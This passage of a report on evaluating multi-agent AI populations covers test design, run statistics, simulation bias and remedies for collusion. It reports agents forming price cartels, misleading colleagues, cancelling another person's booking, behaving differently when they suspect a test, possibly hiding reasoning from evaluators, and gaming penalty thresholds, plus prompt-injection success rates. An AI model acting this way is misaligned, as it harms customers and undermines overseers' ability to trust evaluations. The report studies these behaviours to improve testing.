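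Project Deal gives some reason to expect such gains. Employees found buyers for things they had lying around at home, and 46% of those Anthropic asked said they would pay for a similar service. The participants were volunteers who worked at an AI company and had $100 to spend, so the public may be less enthusiastic.

Faster search could be a larger benefit, since an agent can question a hundred restaurants in the time a person takes to call one. In Magentic Marketplace, most models contacted too few businesses to gain this benefit. Better search tools, or a rule requiring agents to wait for several offers before paying, might recover some of it.

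The comparison is harder for stability because the benefits come on ordinary days and the losses on rare ones. Suppose AI traders halve the average pricing error when the news is accurate and make it six times as large when a false story misleads them all. They would then reduce the overall average error as long as false stories misled them less than about 9% of the time. But one day with a huge error can count the same in an average as many days with small ones, and a fund that trades with borrowed money could go bankrupt on that one day.

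## How a test of a population is built and scored

The conclusion of a multi-agent evaluation can depend on what testers measure. AI traders may seem to improve a market if testers look at the average pricing error, but worsen it if they look at the worst day. Testers also decide which agents take part, what to tell them, what they can see and say, how long they interact, what ends the test and what to compare the result with.

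### Who takes part

Some harms appear only with a particular combination of principals. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company's Slack workspace where personal agents divided up tasks for four employees. One of two data scientists, Alice or Carol, had to work with Bob, but both had said in private messages that they refused to because he had harassed them. If Carol had not objected, her agent could have taken the job without conflict. Because both objected, the job went unfilled in most runs.

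Nobody can test every combination. If eight places can go to any of five models, with repeats allowed, the number of different mixes is

C(8 + 5 − 1, 8) = C(12, 8) = 495.

Instructions matter too, and with four possible prompts for each model, there are 20 kinds of agent and C(27, 8) = 2,220,075 mixes of eight agents. At an hour per run, trying each mix once would take 253 years of computing. If the places also differ, for example because each seller has its own costs, there are 20⁸ arrangements, or 25.6 billion.

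The shortcut that needs the fewest tests is self-play, which fills every place with copies of one agent and takes only one test per kind of agent. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows what self-play can miss. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. In self-play, four of the five models contributed about an equal share, 20 units each, at every value of p above zero. This may not reflect responsible cooperation, because four of the five also contributed when p was zero and contributing was a pure waste. In mixed groups, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made an otherwise successful group fail.

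Huynh and colleagues tested every model alone and every pair of models in every proportion, which covers 55 of the 210 possible mixes for six places. Testing pairs can't reveal a harm that requires three different models, but a random sample of all mixes can, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of mixes. If a tester draws 59 mixes at random and finds none harmful, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all mixes are harmful, provided each test reliably detects harm. The mixes people actually use could be among that 5%, so it makes sense to sample popular agents more often and to add some mixes on purpose, such as eight copies of the market leader.

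According to *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), mixing different models changed a group's consensus far more than giving agents different social roles did. Testers may be able to save money by using fewer invented personalities, but they shouldn't cut back on instructions about goals, which changed prices a great deal in the pricing experiments.

Each run can also be made cheaper, as Willis and colleagues did by having models write their strategies as code. Another way to save money is to try to predict the results of untested mixes. *Physics of Agents* (2026) describes simple rules for how agents revise their answers in a group. In a group of 64 agents, half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rules predicted the agents' next answers with about 80% accuracy. However, the researchers had fitted the rules to the same group's answers to other questions, so this doesn't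 show that the rules would work for a new mix.

### Fixed background populations

Testers can evaluate every model with the same set of unfamiliar agents instead of testing every model against every other. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) does this for agents that learn by trial and error in small video-game worlds. The agents under test, called the focal population, get unlimited practice in a world. In the test, they share it with a background population of bots they have not encountered before. The focal agents are the majority in "resident" mode and the minority in "visitor" mode. The suite has more than 250 such tests, and the number doesn't increase with each new model.

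The main score is the focal agents' average reward, which could favour a harmful agent. An agent that gains 10 points by making the background players lose 15 would score higher than one that gains 8 without reducing their reward. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest using the background players' average reward and how unequally they share it as secondary scores in practical applications. These may matter more than the main score in a test of collective harm.

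The Concordia contest applied the same method to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams entered agents that had to haggle over prices, organise strikes and negotiate alliances. The teams practised on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked their agents on new ones. The average agent scored only 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests that the agents had become too specialised in them.

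A developer could likewise tune an agent to a published set of background bots, so testers need to keep some of the bots secret. Testers also need to replace the bots from time to time, because a bot designed to resemble the agents of 2022 may be a poor stand-in for those of 2026. Every agent in the contest ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, and teams supplied only the software around it. This made the competition fair, but the results can't show what happens when different models interact.

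### Instructions, information and time

Small changes to instructions can greatly change the result. When Taraz and colleagues left confidentiality out of the instructions, 71% of agents revealed that their user wanted to avoid Bob. A general request to keep private matters private cut this to 29%, and a strong, specific one cut it to 1%. In a simulated contest for computing capacity, however, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that better prompts reduced overuse but didn't end it.

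Reid and colleagues advise testers to reword each prompt without changing its meaning and see whether the group's behaviour changes. If it does, testers should report the range of results, because real principals will all phrase their requests differently and a single average would hide the variation.

Agents should also have the information and tools they would have in real use. In the pricing experiments, showing sellers a full list of past prices instead of a summary was enough to raise prices. Communication is harder to get right, because sellers without email can't make an explicit agreement, while a private channel that connects only competitors strongly encourages one. A fairer test would give sellers an ordinary inbox, where rivals' messages arrive among those from suppliers and customers.

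A short test can favour the wrong agents. In the fishing example, the agents that overfished were ahead for three months but far behind by the end of the year. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system over many rounds because failures often take time to develop and spread.

Agents that know which round is the last may cheat in it, as the booking game showed. One remedy is to end the test at random. If there is a 5% chance of stopping after each round, tests last 20 rounds on average, and the agents have the same reason to care about the next round as sellers with a discount factor of 0.95. Stopping as soon as something goes wrong shortens the test but loses information about recovery. Anthropic would have learned nothing about truces if it had ended each coding experiment at the first act of sabotage.

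### Baselines

Reid and colleagues list four useful comparisons: a single agent doing the same work, a human team, the best possible result, and the system's own past performance. As with the restaurant bookings, the choice of comparison can change the conclusion.

To find out whether interaction caused a change, testers need a comparison group of agents that do everything except interact. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave copies of one model a short personality test before and after 30 rounds of discussion about a budget. In one of the two scenarios, their answers shifted by 1.68 points on average. The average shift was 0.76 points for copies that took the test twice with no discussion in between, and 1.45 points for copies that spent the same number of steps thinking alone. So about three quarters of the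 increase over 0.76 points occurred without other agents, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. The second scenario gave almost the same result, so this comparison supports a weaker claim about social interaction than the one in the paper's title.

### Outcomes that disagree

Suppose two models each manage the lake from the earlier example for a year, with five agents and a quota of 10 tons per agent per month. Model A's agents each take 12 tons in odd months and 6 in even months, and the lake always recovers. With model B, one agent takes 30 tons a month and the others take 5 each. In month 11, that agent takes everything the others leave, emptying the lake.

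| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total catch | 540 tons | 600 tons | B |
| Smallest catch of any agent | 108 tons | 55 tons | A |
| How long the lake lasts | All 12 months | 11 months | A |
| Catches above the quota | 50% | 20% | B |

Most people would probably prefer model A, but a tester who looked only at the total catch or at broken rules would choose model B. Counting forbidden acts is easy, but it treats taking 12 tons and taking 80 tons as equally bad.

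Even a success rate can be misleading. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, a group in which everyone contributes 20 units always reaches the target, and each player keeps 20. A group that contributes nothing always fails, but if failure carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, each player keeps 36 units on average. The first group then has the higher success rate but the lower total welfare. At a risk of 90%, players in the second group keep only 4 units on average, so the first group is better on both measures.

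Rankings among agents have a different weakness. In that game, an agent that contributes less than the rest of its group earns more than they do, unless a failure is certain to wipe out everyone's savings. Scoring agents against their own group would therefore reward free-riding. Smith and colleagues ranked agents mainly with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, because raw scores from different scenarios weren't comparable. But Elo ratings are relative, so if every agent in a market became equally more harmful, their ratings would stay the same.

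The safest approach is to report several outcomes and to name the most important one before the test starts. Otherwise a developer can run the test and then choose whichever measure makes its model look best.

### Counting runs

The independent unit is the run, because each run starts afresh. Agents in the same run influence one another, so their results aren't independent. If one seller talks seven others into a cartel, eight agents are colluding but there is only one cartel. Rounds in the same run aren't independent either, since sellers who agree on a price in round 3 and keep it until round 300 have made one agreement, not 298.

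How much a tester would exaggerate by counting agents depends on m, the number of agents in each run, and ρ, the correlation between their results. The agents are worth only as much as

(number of agents) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In ten runs with eight agents each, 80 agents are worth 80 if ρ is 0 and only 10 if ρ is 1. Zheng and colleagues estimated values of ρ from about −0.08 to 0.13 in their main experiments. At 0.13, the 80 agents would be worth about 42. Dependence was therefore modest in their experiments and sometimes absent, but a tester can't know this in advance, and counting runs is safe in either case.

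The cartel results show how much this matters. In Andon Labs' internal simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both models are equally likely to form cartels. In that case, the 13 cartels fell at random among the 24 runs. There are 2,704,156 ways to choose which 12 runs belong to Fable 5, and the number that give it exactly 9 cartels is

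C(13, 9) × C(11, 3) = 715 × 165 = 117,975.

Adding the ways Fable 5 could have 10, 11 or 12 cartels brings the total to 134,576, or 5.0% of all possibilities. A gap of the same size in Opus 4.8's direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. Fable 5 may well be more prone to form cartels, but 24 runs aren't enough to establish that. If the true rates were 75% and 33%, a tester would need about 26 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

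Now suppose that each run had three agents and that all three joined whenever a cartel formed. An evaluator who counted agents rather than runs would compare 27 of 36 with 12 of 36 and get a p-value of about 0.001. The evidence would look very strong, even though the evaluator had run no extra simulations.

Very small experiments can't produce a significant result. With three runs of each model, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10 even if every run of one model scores higher than every run of the other. Finding no harm in a few runs is also weak evidence of safety. Andon Labs saw no cartels in the four September games, but if cartels formed in half of all such games, four in a row would still have none about 6% of the time.

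### How simulations distort harm

More runs make a result more precise without making the simulation more realistic. Some common features of these tests exaggerate harm, and others hide it.

Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in real use. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a fifth of tasks, the measured rate would be 36% instead of 39%, a fairly small error. But models may also suspect a test without writing it down.

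A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, as may have happened when Opus 4.8 fixed prices. Such suspicion therefore hides harm when a model thinks it should impress an examiner and exaggerates harm when a model thinks nothing is at stake. Agents can also mistake real use for a test. Taraz and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report about agents on the real internet that kept reasoning that they might be in a simulation.

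Prompts that reward winning at any cost usually make a test overstate harm, because few principals would give such orders. The effect on cartels is mixed, because the goal of beating rivals in Vending-Bench Arena also encourages agents to break their agreements.

Agents can also cause harm without such prompts. The agents in the Slack experiment had a harmless instruction to handle the planning. Of the 135 agents running on open models that tried to keep their user away from Bob, 107 misled the others about the reason. The researchers had another agent keep asking for reasons and closed off the easy ways out, so this rate is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary office. In a real case from August 2026, a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's booking.

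A test that leaves out law and reputation exaggerates open wrongdoing. Nobody prosecutes a cartel in the Arena. In a real market, suppliers may also stop answering a seller that lies to them. Tacit collusion is different because it is usually legal, so adding a regulator to the pricing experiments might change little. Reputation could even make collusion worse, since a seller known for keeping its promises is a more attractive cartel partner.

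Testing a model against copies of itself can bias the results in either direction. Copies coordinate more easily, which exaggerates harm when coordination causes it. In the pricing experiments, two copies of one model kept prices much higher than a language model paired with a Q-learning agent did. When coordination would have prevented the harm, copies make a population look safer than it is. Models in GT-HarmBench, for example, did better with copies of themselves than with other models. Copies also exaggerate harm that comes from everyone doing the same thing at once, as in the crowded job queue. These effects are not errors if the real population will also consist of copies.

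Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less realistic simulations. This is sensible for rare failures that a simulation probably understates. It doesn't work when a simulation could either understate or overstate the failure rate, and there is little evidence on how large the factor should be. It can also give impossible rates for common failures, since doubling Fable 5's cartel rate of 75% would give 150%.

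### What simulations can predict

A sceptic would say these problems leave very little to learn from simulations. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) supports this view with a resource game in which none of 540 agents took as much as it could. For 141 of them, taking a lot was the only way to stay solvent and would have left nobody else worse off, yet between 22% and 32% of agents in that position went bankrupt. They seem to have been imitating a cooperative player rather than looking after their own interests. Similarly, several of the models Huynh and colleagues tested could identify the choice with the higher payoff at each level of risk, but hardly changed their contributions. If agents act out of habit, a new model version or a differently worded prompt could change the habit, much as cartel-forming appeared and disappeared across Anthropic's models.

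Part of this objection applies only to simulations of people. *Same Method, Different Task* also criticises populations of language models for being nearly all of one type, while people vary. That is a serious flaw in a model of human society. But if the agents in the real market will also be language models, only the test's surroundings are artificial, and a tester needs to know about the agents' sameness and odd habits.

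Simulations can also be useful without predicting exact rates. A single run in which agents form a cartel disproves the claim that they never would. Comparing conditions within one simulation can show which way a change pushes the result, because many of the simulation's flaws affect both conditions equally. For example, a finding that hiding rivals' prices lowers prices is more believable than an estimate of how much it lowers them.

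But even the direction of a result can depend on the set-up. Huynh and colleagues calculated which model would spread if people copied successful agents. In a population of six, it was the model that contributed least, but in a population of 30 it was one that contributed exactly its fair share, at least when the risk was moderate or high. A tester should check that a result holds across several set-ups before relying on it.

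Some evidence suggests that effects found in simulation go in the same direction in real settings. Stronger models got better prices in simulated bargaining and also in Project Deal, which involved real people and their belongings. Real raters preferred a trained model's sales messages about as often as simulated customers did. Evidence from German petrol stations also fits the finding that mixed sellers collude less, although the stations' pricing software wasn't a language model.

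Evidence about the size of harm is much weaker. None of the experiments on cartels, fisheries or escalation compared its rate of harm with the rate for the same agents in real use. Hammond and colleagues called for such comparisons in 2025. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) shows how one could work. It compared 30 simulations of an online forum, each covering 30 days, with 30 separate 30-day periods on a real forum, Voat. But a good match on overall figures would not be enough. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of models can reproduce how much people cooperate overall without reproducing how individuals adapt. Such a group might react quite differently from people if the rules changed.

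Testers can also gather evidence in stages. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simple simulations, then testing a realistic but isolated copy of the system, then running a small pilot with extra human supervision, and only then deploying the agents fully while monitoring them. If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, testers should find out why before continuing.

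Pilots can miss harms too. Reid and colleagues warn that extra supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less. A pilot can also be too small to cause the harm. If 10% of the drivers on Pigou's roads try a navigation agent that chooses the narrow road, and everyone else stays on the wide one, the drivers with the agent take 6 minutes instead of an hour. Once every driver has the agent, the trip takes an hour again.

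## Finding the cause: the model, its instructions or the rules of the market

Simulations can show whether a change increases or reduces a result, so they can also help testers find causes. Testers change one component, keep everything else the same and see whether the harm shrinks.

### Changing one component at a time

The developer trains the model, the deployer (whoever puts the agent to work) writes its instructions, and the market operator or a regulator sets the rules. Finding out which of the three to change therefore also shows who could have prevented the harm.

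Often the harm has more than one cause. Ana's and Ben's assistants would stop holding spare tables if their developer trained them not to, if both users told them not to, or if restaurants charged enough for late cancellations. Since any of these changes would be enough, it makes little sense to ask which one addresses the real cause. It is more useful to ask what the downsides of each change are and whether the party that has to make it has a reason to. Ana loses a point if she alone tells her assistant to hold one table, but a restaurant gains from charging the fee.

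A change can also work only with certain other components. A warning that restrains one model may have no effect on another, so testers need to repeat the comparison with different models and prompts before they trust the result.

### A change in training

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is the best-known case of a developer changing a model's training because of such harm. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic left out one part of the previous model's training after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. That part covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, which try to cheat or manipulate the model.

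Andon Labs reported deceptive and power-seeking business practices by three Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It later found no deception by Opus 4.8, although that model still formed some cartels.

The change seems to have had drawbacks. Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7 in the single-player vending test, where Andon Labs includes suppliers that try to take advantage of the agent. A post on X, reproduced in part by the site Backlist, links the lower score to weaker robustness against exploitative agents. But the missing training may not explain the whole drop. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, so it may have lost more information. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

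Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Digital Applied (2026), a blog citing Anthropic's system card (its published report on the model's tests), gives a success rate of about 9.6% for these attacks, compared with 6.0% for Opus 4.7. If an agent faced ten independent attacks, the chance that at least one worked would be 64% for Opus 4.8 and 46% for Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the missing training is the likely reason. If so, Anthropic reduced one harm between agents but increased another, since a seller could use prompt injection to take a customer's money.

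Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 doesn't isolate one component, because two releases of a model usually differ in many ways. A clean test would be to train two copies of the same model, only one with the business training, and run both in the same market. The improvement also didn't last. The next model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels more often, and Andon Labs called it a step back toward the earlier models. Andon Labs' explanation is that models misbehave if their training rewards it, and then rationalize the misbehavior. If that is right, developers can correct the fault but can also reintroduce it.

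The instructions may be partly responsible. Andon Labs told these agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, and rerunning the same models with a milder instruction would show how much that wording matters.

### Telling agents not to collude

A deployer can forbid collusion. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini in their pricing market, telling the agents to avoid collusion without explaining how. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the Nash price without the instruction and 29% less than the Nash price with it, barely above cost. In a setup where one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices, the instruction lowered the average price from 42% above the Nash price to 2% below it. There were only five runs of each kind, but the changes are far larger than the variation between runs.

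Few businesses would want this result, because at these prices the two patient sellers would each earn about a tenth of what they would earn in ordinary competition. The agents seem to have treated almost any profit as collusion. Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms have an incentive to add such an instruction, and note that a regulator might be unable to check whether a firm had added it.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested a milder message and two changes to the market itself. In the message, Garra told the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and used the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments. P1 warns against undermining profitability, and P2 mentions that undercutting a rival usually raises sales. Garra ran each combination seven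 times.

| Change to the market | Average price with P1 | Average price with P2 | P1 runs above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning about a regulator | 1.58 | 1.45 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 1.43 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The Nash price is 1.47 in the first three rows and 1.39 in the last, because an extra seller makes the market more competitive.

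With P1, the warning removed more than half of the price rise above the Nash level. Profit fell proportionally less. Two sellers charging the average price would have kept 38% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with 78% before the warning. With P2, prices were already below the Nash level, and the warning raised them slightly. A tester who used only P2 might have concluded that the warning was useless or even harmful. With seven runs each, some of these differences could be due to chance.

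### Enforced penalties

In *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, a companion to the paper by Pierucci and colleagues, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban directly with enforcement. They used the market from Lin and colleagues' study of market division, in which two firms choose how much to make of two products and each firm can make one of them more cheaply. They tested Grok-4 Fast, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others, under three conditions:

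- **No governance:** the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit.
- **Written ban:** the prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices.
- **Enforcement:** a program checked each round's public results for signs of collusion. It could issue a warning, then fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspend it. Each agent saw its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover good standing.

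The idea behind enforcement is that a fine deters collusion if

p × S ≥ G,

where p is the probability of punishment, S is what the punishment costs the firm and G is the gain from colluding. In this market, dividing the products perfectly raises each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round, so G is 356. A fine of 35% of that profit comes to 630, which is enough if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. A fine of 100% is enough at 20%.

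Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. If the two firms mirror each other, the score depends only on the share of each firm's output that is its cheaper product. That share is 64% in the Nash equilibrium. A higher share scores at least 1, rising to 2 above 67%, 3 above 74% and 4 above 84%.

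| Agents | No governance | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast agents | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Mixed pairs, average | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |
| All runs, average | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of all runs scored as severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |

With 90 runs per condition, enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The ban had little overall effect and seemed to backfire with GPT-5 Mini. Even under enforcement, agents drew at least one warning or other penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

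The comparison somewhat favors the penalties over the ban. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tuned the penalties in earlier trials, keeping versions that reduced severe scores, but they used one fixed text for the ban. The enforcement condition also combined fines with an instruction, because its notices told firms to diversify across products, which directly lowers the score. Running the notices without fines, and the fines without the advice, would separate the two effects.

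A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't measure what customers pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that firms in Lin and colleagues' study often settled on a split of about 80 to 5. If each firm makes 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, the score is 4, but each product sells for 57.50. That is less than the Nash price of 63.33, so customers are better off than in ordinary competition. If each firm makes 38 units of the product that costs it less to make and 22 of the other, the score is 0, but each product sells for 70 and customers lose a third of their surplus.

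The profit figures suggest that this problem affected the results. Without governance, the two firms together earned about 79,800 per run, as much as they would have earned in about 28 rounds at the Nash equilibrium. In any run longer than that, they earned less than they would have by competing normally. The study is good evidence that enforcement can stop agents from dividing a market, but only weak evidence that it lowers prices.

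This may also explain why the same OpenAI model responded differently to a ban in the two studies. Keppo and colleagues measured prices, which fell sharply. In the quantity market, an agent trying to compete harder might have made more of its cheaper product, which would have raised its collusion score while lowering the price.

### Changing the market without telling the agents

Garra's hidden penalty is a cleaner test of incentives because the agents received no advice and didn't know a regulator existed. They saw only lower profits after prices had been high for a while. The penalty grew with the market's average price over the last 25 periods and with each seller's own recent overcharging. With P1, it brought the average price down to 1.51, close to the Nash price.

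Collusion was still profitable despite the penalty, though. If both sellers had consistently charged 1.65, each would have earned about 20% more per period, after the penalty, than at the Nash price. The agents may have moved away from high prices because profits looked disappointing, without working out which price was best for them. More capable agents might find the collusive prices that are still profitable. To set the penalty, a real regulator would also have to estimate the Nash price, which requires good information about costs and demand.

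Adding a third seller lowered prices most, even though that seller chose its prices at random from a narrow range around the old Nash price. The average price with P1 fell by 0.40, and the drop in the Nash price accounts for only 0.08 of this. But adding a competitor is harder for a regulator than adding a line of text, because someone has to run the new business.

Cobben and colleagues found that rule changes also helped in the written dilemmas of GT-HarmBench, where models succeeded in 61% of cases on average. Changes such as letting the players exchange messages improved outcomes by up to 31%. The improvement may not carry over to a live market, because a new rule in a written dilemma is mainly more text for the model to read, and the model never has to learn from experience whether anyone enforces it.

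### Can better alignment fix the problem?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat multi-agent alignment as a problem of designing institutions instead of shaping agents' preferences. Their experiment doesn't compare the two approaches, because they never changed a model's training. It shows that one written ban didn't reliably change what three existing models did. A developer might still train a model that obeys the ban, or one that avoids the banned behavior without being told to.

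The vending simulations suggest that alignment can prevent at least one collective harm, the formation of cartels. Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors, and the three models in the September 2026 Arena games didn't collude at all, even though nobody punished cartels. But this evidence covers only conduct that a model can recognise as wrong, so it doesn't show whether alignment can prevent congestion or price matching.

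Training and rules also reach different agents. A change a developer makes to its model applies in every market where the model is used, including those with no regulator, but doesn't affect rival models. A market operator's rule applies to every agent in that market, whoever built it. There is a good case for using both against cartels, because well-trained models rarely collude and penalties restrain the models that do. For congestion, the operator can do more than the developer, so a toll or quota is probably the better remedy.

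### Remedies that only hide the conduct

An agent can also respond to a remedy by avoiding only the behaviour that the test measures. The risk is high in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues because the program that issues fines monitors the same kinds of specialisation and dominance that determine the final score. They acknowledge that agents might learn to game the program's fixed thresholds. Two firms that diversified as the notices advised, but kept total output low, could get a perfect score and still overcharge customers. Scoring the same runs by price would show whether this happened.

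Opus 4.8 may be hiding a willingness to collude. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports fear of getting caught as one of its findings. A forum critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, adds that Anthropic probably underestimates how often the model recognises a test, and that some of the model's reasoning may never appear in the text that evaluators read. The critique concludes that some of the verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe. Testers could investigate by varying only the chance of punishment. If cartels return when the model believes nobody is watching, the training has mainly taught it to be cautious.

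Agents' notes are an unreliable substitute for measuring prices. The warning about a regulator seems to have barely changed the number of sentences per run that mention a price war, which went from about 38 to 36. Garra reports a drop in the total from 1,610 to 503 and takes this as a sign that agents thought about price wars less, but the first total seems to come from 42 runs and the second from 14. The number per run fell from 41 to 30 with P1 but rose from about 36 to 42 with P2. An agent could also stop writing about price wars and keep its prices high.

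## What developers and public institutes test before release

Anthropic could change Opus 4.8's training because someone had noticed how earlier models behaved. If nobody tests for a harm before release, customers may be the first to find it.

Developers describe their tests in system cards, which they publish with each model, and in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

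A multi-agent test could measure how well a group does its job (capability), whether its members do anything wrong (misconduct), or what happens to everyone affected (collective outcome). A group can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a cartel of vending agents that sells out every day at a high price is very capable, but its members are colluding and its customers are overcharged.

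### Anthropic's system cards

In August 2026, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic capability tests in the Claude Opus 5 card.

Anthropic has published capability tests of teams of its models. A blog post titled *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes one in which Opus 4.5 directed a team of other Claude models as they searched for information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, includes team results on two search benchmarks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, has a section on teams.

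| Model | Test | Part of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Team search | Capabilities |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Team search on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA | Capabilities |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests by Andon Labs | Alignment assessment |
| Claude Opus 5 | Teams on BrowseComp and ProgramBench | Capabilities |

All the team tests measure capability, and every agent in a team works for the same principal. On BrowseComp, for example, a team using Opus 4.6 answered 86.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.7% for the best single agent.

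Capability tests can also reveal something about conduct. When Anthropic rechecked the BrowseComp results for answers the agents had reached in unintended ways, it found 3 more cases for the best single agent and 11 for the team. The team's higher count may only mean that a team reads more web pages and so comes across more leaked answers.

Anderson's view is better supported on safety. No heading in the alignment part of the Opus 5 card mentions groups of agents, although the tests under those headings could still involve several. Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test, the automated behavioural audit, puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5 had the best results of any Anthropic model up to then. Yet Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games of its round in the Arena, which TechFeed dates to 24 July, the same day as the card.

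These results are consistent, because a model can do well overall in an audit of many kinds of conduct and still have one serious weakness.

The Arena measures profit, and Andon Labs looks for misconduct in what the agents wrote and did, but nobody adds up what the customers lost. Anthropic has also treated Vending-Bench as a measure of performance. A correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 concerns the reasoning setting at which the model did best on Vending-Bench.

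Newer system cards may cover more. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the agentic safety tests mainly cover malicious users and instructions hidden in what an agent reads. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says its alignment tests now also include "longer tasks, impossible tasks, and scenarios modeled on real incidents". Several recent incidents involved groups of agents, so this change could bring real multi-agent safety tests into the cards if Anthropic recreates the whole group, but not if it tests one agent and scripts the others.

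According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content in public package registries, where programmers share code. Publishing such content harms outsiders, but one agent can do it alone.

These examples all come from Anthropic, so although they can disprove a claim about every system card, they don't show what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI test before a release. Some other companies study interacting agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes work by Google DeepMind on congestion and on agents that coordinate without communicating. It also describes a Microsoft test of a network of agents, which found risks that arise only at the network level, such as false information that grows as agents pass it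 on. Research like this can lead to release tests, but a company may publish it without ever applying it to a new model.

### What researchers have built

A developer that wanted to test populations would find plenty of research but few ready-made tests. One literature survey, written for a college class, found 32 papers with multi-agent evaluations of language models. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, about half measured conflict and only 5 measured collusion. (Some papers count more than once.)

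All five collusion papers used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which players on a secret team try to fool everyone else. Because the rules require deception, a good score shows that agents can collude, but not that they would choose to when running a shop.

The survey started with the first 500 results of a Google Scholar keyword search, which OpenAI's o1 model narrowed to 85. A manual review cut these to 29 papers, and 3 more came from references and colleagues. The newest works in the bibliography date from spring 2025, so the survey is now old for this field.

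The survey also seems to have missed relevant work. Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments and Lin and colleagues' study of market division both came out in 2024, and neither used a party game. The search terms included "multi-agent" along with "evaluation" or "benchmark", and an economist writing about collusion may use none of these words. So the survey is decent evidence that people who build AI benchmarks had neglected collusion, but it understates how much researchers in general knew about it.

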